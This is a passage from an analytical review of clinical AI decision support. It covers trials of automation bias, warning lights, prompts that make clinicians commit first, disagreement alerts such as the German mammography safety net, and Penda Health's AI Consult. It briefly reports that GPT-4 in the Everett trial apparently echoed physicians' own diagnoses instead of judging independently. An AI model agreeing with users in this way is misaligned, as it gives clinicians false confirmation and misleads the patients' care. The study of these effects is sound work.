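These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the physicians who read the bad advice may have lost even more.

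The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better on their own. The AI was also wrong half the time, far more often than any system a hospital would knowingly buy. The trial is still good evidence that 20 hours of training doesn't protect physicians from wrong advice, even when they can choose not to read it.

### The second Lahore trial: a stated accuracy and a traffic light

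The same team then tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) posted the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* in June 2026. This time 72 AI-trained physicians judged six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and both groups received advice with clinically significant errors in three of them. The control group saw the advice alone. The other group also saw two cues:

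- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, which was the same for every case;
- a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

The rating was the average of confidence ratings from three language models. The trial's registration, as ClinicalTrials.Veeva reproduces it, lists them as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also supplied the advice, so the three raters were not all independent of the adviser.

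| Light | Average rating from the three models |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's stated accuracy |
| Orange | At or above the stated accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

Green required complete certainty from all three models, which is sensibly cautious. The rule for red was weaker because it used the average rating, which can hide one model's low rating. If the stated accuracy was 90% (an illustrative figure) and the three ratings were 100%, 100% and 75%, the average would be about 92% and the light would be orange rather than red. A designer more worried about missed errors could use the lowest of the three ratings instead.

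Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which physicians had seen the cues. The result is encouraging, and the physicians used a current type of AI, which is rare in research on engagement alerts. But the confidence interval is wide, ranging from a benefit too small to matter much to one about as large as the harm in the first trial.

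The two trials used different models, and the second had no group with error-free advice, so it could not measure how much harm the erroneous advice did. Comparing its 7.6 with the first trial's 14.0 therefore does not show that the cues undo half of that harm.

### What the second trial leaves open

Every physician in the treatment group saw both cues, so we can't tell which one helped. The light is an output warning, but the stated accuracy is a general caution, and the evidence on general cautions is mixed. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues followed faulty alerts despite a warning that the software was sometimes wrong. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments in a medical context that such warnings made people less likely to take on the AI's bias. If the stated accuracy produced most of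 the benefit in Lahore, a hospital could display one sentence on the screen instead of paying to run three models on every case. A trial with four groups (neither cue, each one alone, and both) would separate the effects of the two cues.

The effect on good advice matters just as much, but the abstract gives a single score for all six vignettes and no separate result for the three without errors. The reported gain of about 7.5 points could mean that the cues made physicians more careful and improved their scores equally on both kinds of case. It could also be the average of a 20-point gain on the faulty cases and a 5-point loss on the sound ones. That second pattern raises the average score when half of the answers are wrong, but would lower it if only 5% were wrong, because the loss would fall on 95% of cases.

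Warnings that an AI answer may be wrong could also lead clinicians to reject correct advice. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested support meant to help people decide how far to trust an overconfident AI. People followed its wrong advice less often, but their rate of neglecting correct advice rose from 73% to 80%, and the support did not significantly improve accuracy.

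The lights may also have looked better in the trial than they would in a hospital, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves and chose clinically significant ones. Models that read a recommendation altered in this way have a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. When ChatGPT makes an error by itself, the other models are more likely to make the same one, and GPT-5.1 would be rating its own mistake. The trial shows how physicians respond to a light that presumably worked fairly well, but it provides much less evidence of how well the light works on errors that the AI makes by itself.

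Most of the published design matches the registered plan, but the preprint reports 72 physicians and the registered target was 50. A copy of the record on Syfrah (2026), a site that tracks trials, was last updated in March 2026. It still lists a target of 50 and gives 1 July as the date the last physician is expected to finish. The preprint appeared a month before that date.

Neither the registration nor the abstract explains the extra 22 physicians. Adding participants because many people volunteered would do no harm, but adding them after looking at the results, and stopping once the difference became significant, would make a chance finding more likely. There is no sign that the researchers did this. The extra physicians matter because the result is not far from the threshold for significance. With 50 physicians, the same difference and a similar spread of scores would have given an interval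 of roughly 0 to 15 points. Qazi and colleagues promise to release anonymized participant data when a journal publishes the article, so other researchers should be able to examine the result more closely.

Tiredness and alert fatigue are missing too. The second trial's registration and the first trial's record on MedPath both list tiredness during long shifts as a cause of automation bias, but neither includes a measure of tiredness. The registered outcomes are the reasoning score and the accuracy of the top diagnosis. Each physician saw at most six lights in a session of about 75 minutes, an average of more than 12 minutes per case. A family doctor may have less time than that for the whole appointment. This trial could not show whether she would still look at the light after six months, when she would have seen thousands.

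### How many warnings are false

In the Lahore trials, the physicians who received altered advice saw errors in half of their cases. An AI in routine use should be wrong much less often, so a larger share of warnings would be false alarms, even if the warning software worked equally well.

Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. The warning software flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the correct answers unflagged (its specificity).

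| | AI wrong | AI right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that point to a real error. Here it is 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%, so about seven out of ten warnings are false. The value is this low, despite the 80% and 90% figures, because the AI is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. With so many correct answers, even a low rate of false warnings produces more false warnings than true ones.

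The general formula, with p as the AI's error rate, is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

With the same warning software and different AIs, it gives:

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | True warnings | False warnings | Positive predictive value | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 100 |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
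| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |

At the error rate the Lahore physicians faced, shown in the first row, most warnings would have been correct. In the last row, all but one of every 13 or 14 warnings are false alarms, and the only change is that the AI makes fewer errors. For 30% of warnings to be correct again with an AI that makes 10 errors per 1,000, the warning software would need a specificity of about 98%.

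The developer can increase specificity by setting a higher threshold for warnings, but the system will then miss more errors. In the 50-error example, a stricter setting might have a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of only 50%. The clinician would then see 25 true warnings and 19 false ones, a much better ratio, but would get no warning for 25 errors instead of 10. People also respond less to warnings as false ones accumulate, so the setting that flags the most errors may not lead clinicians to correct the most.

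A false warning does little harm if the clinician can dismiss it after a glance at the scan, but much more if it leads to a biopsy or makes her abandon a correct diagnosis. A true warning helps only if she can do better than the AI on that case. Cases that are difficult for a model are often difficult for people too, and a warning gives her reason to doubt the AI's answer but doesn't provide a better one.

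### False reassurance when no warning appears

In the example, 10 of the 865 answers without a warning are wrong. Before the clinician sees whether an answer has a warning, the chance that it is wrong is 5%. If there is no warning, the chance falls to about 1.2%, or one in 87. She can reasonably check these answers less closely, and saving that effort is a large part of the system's purpose. The danger is that she stops checking them altogether.

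A green light may reduce people's effort further, because it looks like approval. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when an AI's predictions were confident. Their experiment was about online fact-checking, not medicine, but a green light means much the same as a confident prediction. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents an economic model in which this loss of effort can outweigh the benefit of a better AI.

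Radiologists do badly when AI gives a wrong answer without a warning. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. None of the 27 radiologists was expecting warnings. Radiologists who had learned to rely on warnings might have even less reason to question an answer without one.

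False reassurance could cancel the benefit of the warnings, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the clinician catches 30 of the AI's 50 errors (60%) without warnings. With them, she catches 90% of the 40 errors that the system flags. Even if she accepts every unflagged answer, she catches 36 errors, six more than before. But most of the warnings are false. If she takes them less seriously as a result and catches only 60% of the flagged errors, while still accepting every unflagged answer, she catches 24, fewer than she would without warnings.

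Showing only the red light would avoid appearing to approve the other answers. This may not change much in the long run, because clinicians who see a red light on every doubtful answer will soon take its absence as approval. The green light may also be worth keeping, because in the Harvard-funded experiments, telling people that a case was typical improved their predictions beyond the benefit from warnings. People who know where the AI is reliable can interfere with it less there and spend the time on doubtful cases. But the experiments measured average deviation from the best prediction, so they don't show how people responded to the rare wrong answers that were endorsed.

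A trial could measure this directly by showing clinicians the same wrong answers with and without a green light and comparing how many they catch. The second Lahore trial's registration includes a plan to compare results across signals. But green required a rating of 100% from all three models, so few, if any, of the planted errors are likely to have received a green light.

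## Prompts that require the clinician to act before accepting the AI's answer

A required-action prompt appears whether the AI's answer is good or bad, and is meant to get the clinician to think about the patient instead of just approving what is on the screen. A warning light, by contrast, can help only with errors that the software can detect.

### Four forms, from least to most work

The lightest form is a short delay. The AI's reply to the message about the vomiting child appears after, say, 20 seconds, and until then the doctor sees only what the parent wrote. Ideally, she starts to form her own view while she waits, but on a busy day she will probably spend the time on the next message in her inbox.

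A question or checklist is meant to guide the clinician's thinking as well as slow her down. "What is the most dangerous thing this could be?" might remind her of ketoacidosis when a general instruction to be careful would not. But a hurried clinician can tick every box in two seconds, or answer an open question with a single letter if the software accepts it.

The software can also prompt the clinician for a reason before she accepts the AI's answer. Giving a reason should make her look for supporting evidence in the chart, and she may find none. But she will soon learn which reason is quickest to select if they come in a menu, and she can paste in the AI's own explanation if she has to type one. The prescribing system that Lyell and colleagues built instead prompted doctors for a reason when they overrode an alert. Applying that rule to AI advice would make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

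The most demanding form requires her to record her own diagnosis before the AI's appears. This should produce a judgement that the AI can't have influenced. She can get round it by entering something vague like "abdominal pain", knowing that she can replace it with the AI's answer a moment later. A vague entry is at least visible in the record, unlike an empty pause. But if she does the step properly, she has done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. (The software can then also show a disagreement alert if the two diagnoses differ.)

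### From diagnostic time-outs to cognitive forcing

These prompts are older than modern medical AI. Many diagnostic errors come from bias or from combining information badly, not from a lack of knowledge, so researchers looked for ways to interrupt quick judgements. These included diagnostic time-outs (deliberate pauses before the clinician settles on a diagnosis), checklists, and asking the clinician to rule out a specific alternative. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) review this work in *To Trust or to Think* and report that these steps improve diagnostic accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias in advance. That fits the first Lahore trial, in which 20 hours of training did not protect physicians from bad advice.

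Buçinca and colleagues then tested the idea on AI advice. Their 199 participants were not clinicians but people doing paid online tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

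- the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds, during which the screen said that the AI was processing the image;
- the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button to see it;
- the participant made a decision first, then saw the suggestion and could change the decision.

Taken together, the forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the ordinary ones, but participants still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance most also got the worst ratings from users. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

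It's uncertain how much of this applies in a hospital. The 30-second delay was presented as processing time, and clinicians who use a tool every day would soon work out that it wasn't. The button is also a weak safeguard, because the advice in the first Lahore trial was optional too and still misled physicians.

Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022), in *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, argued that telling physicians to proceed with caution is too vague to help them. They also doubted that explanations would solve the problem, because an explanation generated after the fact can give people a false impression that they understand the AI. They wanted designers to add prompts for reflection to the screen. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's chance of surviving for a year after a procedure could include brief questions or a checklist for the physician.

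The article presents an argument rather than trial results, and the experiments it relies on for interface design mostly come from outside medicine. It describes its approach as nudging, which means steering people while leaving them free to choose. A compulsory checklist goes further because the physician can still choose any answer but can't skip the questions, so the hospital needs better evidence that the questions help.

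### Which question to ask: an experiment on AI-assisted writing

The best recent comparison of different prompts used writing tasks rather than clinical ones. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. For each task, an AI system supplied a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback.

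One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, who just clicked "Proceed". The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question than for asking either question at all. The what-if group did slightly worse than the control group, which could easily be chance but could also mean that a hypothetical question distracts people from checking the work.

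The results also conflict with each other. In the raw figures, the assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback. But in a statistical model that adjusted for individual differences and for the task, its odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the control group. People were also less accurate on the tasks with errors in the raw figures, but more accurate on them in the model. One possible explanation is that accurate and inaccurate answers were swapped in the model. If so, the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question, but a hospital shouldn't rely on either version until the conflict is resolved.

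Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, but they were no better at catching errors with both than with the assumptions question alone, and using both took more mental effort. In separate interviews with 12 people, both questions often led participants to go back to source material they had skipped. A designer would want doctors to go back to a patient's chart in the same way.

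### The Everett trial: clinician first or AI first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the most demanding form of these prompts with 70 physicians in the United States. Nearly all were in internal medicine, and 39 were still in specialist training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

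The AI was GPT-4 with custom instructions. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave it the case and could read its diagnoses and suggested next steps before writing their own answers. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google or a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its assessment, and had to either revise or keep their answers.

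After both assessments, the system could produce a synthesis, a table of the candidate diagnoses that showed whether each came from the physician, the AI or both, with a short critique of each. The physician could then discuss the case with the AI before submitting final answers.

| | Clinician without AI | Clinician first, then AI | AI first, then clinician | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
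| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Average time per case | – | 688 s | 631 s | – |

Both groups did better with AI than physicians did without it, by 6.8 percentage points for clinician-first (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 for AI-first (4.7 to 15). The trial had no group that worked without AI throughout, so the comparison uses the clinician-first group's initial answers. That group also looked at each case a second time, which may explain some of its improvement.

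AI-first physicians scored 3.0 points higher overall, but the difference was not significant (interval -1.7 to 7.6). The trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points, so this result doesn't show that the two orders are equivalent. On the parts that matter most for treatment, the final diagnosis and the next steps, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

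The trial didn't test whether physicians catch the AI's errors, so this result may not count against having them record a diagnosis first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone scored 12 points higher than the unaided physicians. The physicians took part in December 2024 and January 2025, and newer models would probably have had an even bigger lead. When the AI is that much better, almost anything that moves physicians closer to its answers will raise their scores, including uncritical copying. If the AI had been wrong in half of the cases, as in Lahore, moving closer to its answers could have lowered their scores. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier, non-clinical study in which people made better decisions when they made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation.

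Some answers got worse even though the AI's advice was good overall. In the clinician-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12. Eleven of the 12 fell by a single point.

The trial's custom instructions told the AI to analyse each case independently, but in the clinician-first group its input included the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases from each group. The AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Language models tend to agree with their users, so the AI may have been repeating the physician's ideas. A physician who takes that as an independent second opinion will become more confident without good reason.

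This flaw should be easy to fix. The software can run the AI on the case alone, store its answer, and reveal it after the physician has recorded hers, so that neither assessment can influence the other. The clinician-first arm of this trial wasn't a fair test of that design, because the AI read the physician's assessment before producing its own.

The synthesis also appeared automatically for clinician-first physicians, while AI-first physicians could choose whether to see it. The system failed to show it in 10% of clinician-first cases. Six physicians, all in the clinician-first group, failed to follow the procedure in at least one case. Some pasted in the case without their own answers, even though a researcher was running the session. Doctors working alone would probably leave out their own answers more often.

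### Keeping or deleting the AI's findings

A clinician who has formed her own opinion still has to be willing to stand by it, which may depend partly on whether anyone can later see that she disagreed with the AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

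The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they received results that they believed came from real AI products, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of the 90 wrong. The researchers told them that the hospital would keep the AI's findings from one session and delete those from another. In the last session, the findings would again be kept, and the results also included a box around each suspicious area.

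| Session | Missed cancers when the AI wrongly said "normal" (4 images) | Unnecessary follow-up when the AI wrongly said "abnormal" (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same images) | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Findings kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Findings deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Findings kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results did a lot of harm in every condition. Deleting the AI's findings reduced unnecessary follow-up by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03). Missed cancers also fell, but that change was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggested that radiologists feel safer agreeing with an AI finding that is on record, since a lawyer could later use a disagreement against them.

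That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is very thin. The analysis covered only five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had doubted the cover story and hadn't noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. The five each read eight images, making 40 decisions in all, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two decisions. For missed cancers, the difference is about one decision in 20. The radiologists knew they were in a study and couldn't be sued, so the effect might be larger in practice.

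The boxes helped radiologists even with cancers that the AI had missed and so had not marked. Perhaps the radiologists spent less effort on the marked images and had more left for the others. That would count against the worry that boxes draw attention away from everything else. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice with the same 90 images may explain some of the improvement.

Deleting AI findings is a poor policy, even if it does make radiologists more independent, because the hospital then can't find out how often the AI was wrong or whether it misled anyone. It would be better to keep the findings and make disagreement routine, for instance by asking radiologists for a short reason whether they accept or reject the AI's answer.

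### Withholding the AI's answer in selected cases

The software can withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead, so that the clinician has to make the diagnosis without it. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of this in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order.

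The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 8,000 readings with AI, it corrected 833 wrong diagnoses but made 132 correct ones wrong. Those 132 were nearly half of the 290 remaining mistakes. The screen showed the AI's confidence, and the researchers had warned participants about low-confidence answers, but clinicians still followed some of those answers. In interviews afterwards, they all denied that the AI had misled them.

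Misleading answers were most common when the AI was unsure. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed to withhold its answer whenever it put the probability of a tear between about 10% and 88%. That applied to 16 of the 200 scans. They replaced each clinician's AI-assisted diagnosis of those scans with the one the same clinician had made without AI:

| | AI always shown | AI withheld on 16 scans | Change |
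|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses that the AI turned wrong | 132 | 77 | −41.7% |
| Wrong diagnoses that the AI corrected | 833 | 806 | −3.2% |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 | −8.6% |

The 8.6% fall in all mistakes is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 41.7% fall in misled readings, which follows almost automatically from the method. A reading counts as misled only if the clinician was right without AI, so putting back the unaided diagnosis removes every such case on the scans where the AI's answer was withheld. Even the 8.6% is probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the range from the same readings they used to test it.

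No clinician ever worked with the withholding system, so its effect in practice is unknown. A clinician who got no answer would know that the case is difficult, and might be more careful. But she might also trust the remaining answers more, and those accounted for 77 of the 132 misleading events. Like an output warning, withholding doesn't stop wrong answers that the AI gives with high confidence.

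Whether to withhold the AI's answer depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated people working with an AI whose doubtful predictions a second model could hide. Hiding them improved joint performance when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate. A hospital that withholds answers should therefore check after each upgrade of the AI whether withholding still helps, because the AI may now outperform staff on cases where its answers used to be risky.

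### Time, annoyance and good advice wrongly rejected

Required-action prompts take time in every case, including the great majority in which the AI is right. In the Everett trial, clinician-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, which was not significant. When the researchers excluded the six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was significant. At 20 cases a day, an extra 92 seconds per case adds about half an hour.

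For quick tasks, the extra time can cancel out all the time AI saves. The clinicians in the knee study averaged 14.0 seconds per scan without AI and 9.4 with it. If they had to record their own diagnosis first, each scan would again take at least 14 seconds. A 30-second delay like the one in the 2021 experiment would make each scan take about four times as long as it did with AI.

Annoyance matters because annoyed people look for ways around the prompt. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) warn that clinicians may see verification tasks as unnecessary "rubber stamping", and that these tasks can add to fatigue. The Everett trial is more encouraging, since more than 95% of physicians in both groups enjoyed working with the tool. But the physicians were volunteers, paid for a single hour, and most already used generative AI. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens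 when the prompt becomes routine. The German train drivers were responding to theirs automatically within months, and hard stops in medication ordering, which block an order until the doctor deals with them, raise the same concern.

A clinician who has committed to a diagnosis may defend it and reject the AI's advice even when the AI is right. This is the least visible drawback of these prompts. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, a preprint about radiologists and less specialised doctors reading head CT scans, states in its title that rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice.

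Suppose a prompt makes clinicians catch an extra 20% of the AI's errors, but also makes them wrongly reject an extra 1% of its correct answers (both figures are illustrative). With p as the AI's error rate, the prompt reduces the total number of mistakes only if:

0.20 × p > 0.01 × (1 − p)

The prompt prevents as many mistakes as it causes when p is about 4.8%. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the prompt prevents 20 mistakes and causes nine. If the AI is wrong in only 10, the prompt prevents two and causes about ten. This comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, which is often wrong. Missing ketoacidosis can kill a child, while wrongly rejecting the stomach-virus reply might lead to an unnecessary blood test, so a prompt could be worthwhile for that message even if it caused more mistakes than it prevented.

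None of the clinical studies measured both sides of this calculation for a required-action prompt. Until one does, it makes sense to require clinicians to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer only when a missed error would be serious and the clinician is about as good as the AI or better. When the AI is clearly better and the possible harm is small, the Everett trial gives some reason to show the AI's answer first.

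## Alerts shown when the clinician and the AI disagree

With a disagreement alert, the clinician decides first. The software then compares her decision with the AI's and shows a message only if the two differ by more than a set amount. As with the prompts that require her to record her own diagnosis, the AI can't influence her first judgement. But she doesn't have to read the AI's answer when it agrees with hers.

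### What counts as a disagreement

For a yes-or-no decision, any difference is a disagreement. For a number, the designer has to choose a threshold, and a fixed gap between the two estimates can work poorly. For the pathologists estimating tumour cells, for example, the cutoff for an adequate sample was 25%. An alert that appears whenever the pathologist and the AI are more than 10 points apart would appear for estimates of 40% and 60%, although both mean that the sample is adequate, but not for 22% and 28%, where the pathologist would reject the sample and the AI would accept it. An alert tied to the 25% cutoff would get both cases right, but it would also interrupt the pathologist over estimates of 24% and 26%, a difference well within normal error.

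The number of alerts also depends on how often the clinician and the AI make the same mistakes. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question wrongly in 100 of 1,000 cases (an illustrative figure). Software that comments on every case interrupts 1,000 times. A disagreement alert appears only when exactly one of them is wrong:

| | Alerts | Alerts where the clinician is wrong | Clinician's errors with no alert |
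|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent (10 cases in common) | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| Half of the mistakes are shared (50 cases) | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The system in the second row misses five times as many of the clinician's errors, but it would seem better to her because she sees fewer alerts and they are right just as often. The hospital can discover the extra missed errors only by following up patients whose cases triggered no alert.

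In breast screening, AI and clinicians can miss many of the same cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 mammograms from five National Health Service screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI detected 25.0% of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a mammogram has passed as normal. At that setting, a disagreement alert could have helped with at most a quarter of these cancers, because the AI missed the rest too, although some were probably not visible on the mammogram. When the researchers ran the AI at working clinics, they found that its threshold needed recalibrating, so a setting that produces a tolerable number of alerts in old data may not do so in practice.

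### The safety net in German breast screening

The best field data on disagreement alerts come from PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

German breast screening already guards against individual mistakes by having two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In PRAIM, each radiologist could read an examination in the usual software or in a viewer made by the German company Vara, some of whose staff took part in the study.

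Vara's AI gives each examination a score from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). Only about 1.5% of examinations scored above the threshold for the alert, which Vara calls the safety net. If a radiologist using the viewer judged one of those examinations normal, the alert appeared and marked the suspicious region. The radiologist then had to reconsider and either accept or reject the suggestion.

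| Stage | Examinations | Share of the 260,739 in the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist had judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 | 0.9% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 0.4% |
| Woman recalled for tests | 541 | 0.2% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 0.08% |

The alert appeared in about one in 117 examinations. Without the comparison step, it would have appeared 1,726 more times, all for examinations the radiologists had already called suspicious.

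Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, and 9% of alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. That positive predictive value is well above the rate of cancer diagnosis in the study, which was about six in 1,000 women. A false alert usually required no more than another look at the image. For every cancer found through the safety net, 1.7 women without cancer came back for tests, compared with 5.9 for all recalls in the AI group.

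Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most, but the second radiologist might have caught some without an alert. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to a milk duct. Some of these would never have harmed the woman, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

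The alert can go to someone other than the person who made the decision. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, describe a system in which the AI checks examinations after two people have read them and sends some for further arbitration. The system found additional cancers. An arbitrator who took no part in the earlier readings has no decision to defend, but the hospital has to pay for another reading.

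### Why PRAIM can't settle how much the AI helped

PRAIM was an observational study in which radiologists chose which software to use for each examination, and the choice sometimes depended on the AI. The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal", and radiologists could already see this label in the list of cases waiting to be read. Some read those examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. This left a disproportionate share of the cancers in the control group.

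The researchers learned of this habit during the study and corrected for it by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After it, they were 6.7 and 5.7, so the rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

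More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the correction. The 204 cancers found after alerts provide some independent support for the correction, since they amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the corrected difference of 1.0. But the study compared two whole reading systems, so it can't separate the effect of the safety net from that of the "normal" label.

### The "normal" label

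The AI labelled 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal. Radiologists still read them, but they saw the label before looking at the images, so the label, unlike the safety net, could influence their first judgement. Another 39% had neither a label nor a score high enough for an alert, so a radiologist who missed a cancer in one of them got no help from the AI.

The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the label and 30 seconds for those with neither the label nor the safety net. Some of that difference would exist without the label, because clearly normal images are quicker to read, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group. They suggest that the label may reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias, which is usually considered a harm.

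The same bias could make radiologists miss cancers, and the raw figures give some reason to worry. Among examinations that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 13 cancers per 100,000 in the AI group, where they saw the label (20 in 154,891), and 23 per 100,000 in the control group, where they did not (25 in 107,164).

However, these are very few cancers, and the figures aren't corrected for how radiologists chose their software. A radiologist who noticed something odd in Vara's viewer may have switched to the usual software before reporting it, which could have moved the cancer into the control group. Radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose examinations the AI had rated normal (12.3 per 1,000, compared with 10.8 in the control group), which doesn't suggest that they were accepting those ratings without checking. Neither count includes cancers in examinations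 that both the AI and the radiologists judged normal.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Outside radiology, a clinician makes many decisions about each patient, and there may be no single answer to compare with the AI's. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box then appeared on her screen with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect (WEMU, *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

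The message came from AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's development and first large test.

The first version required clinicians to ask for help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes a single button with four kinds of feedback to choose from. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a physician panel reviewed 1,469 records from this period. Clinicians had left their notes unchanged in 62% of the encounters. The panel found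 actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%, whereas Penda's own audit of 100 cases had found none.

The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends her notes to GPT-4o and displays one of three results:

- a green tick if there are no concerns;
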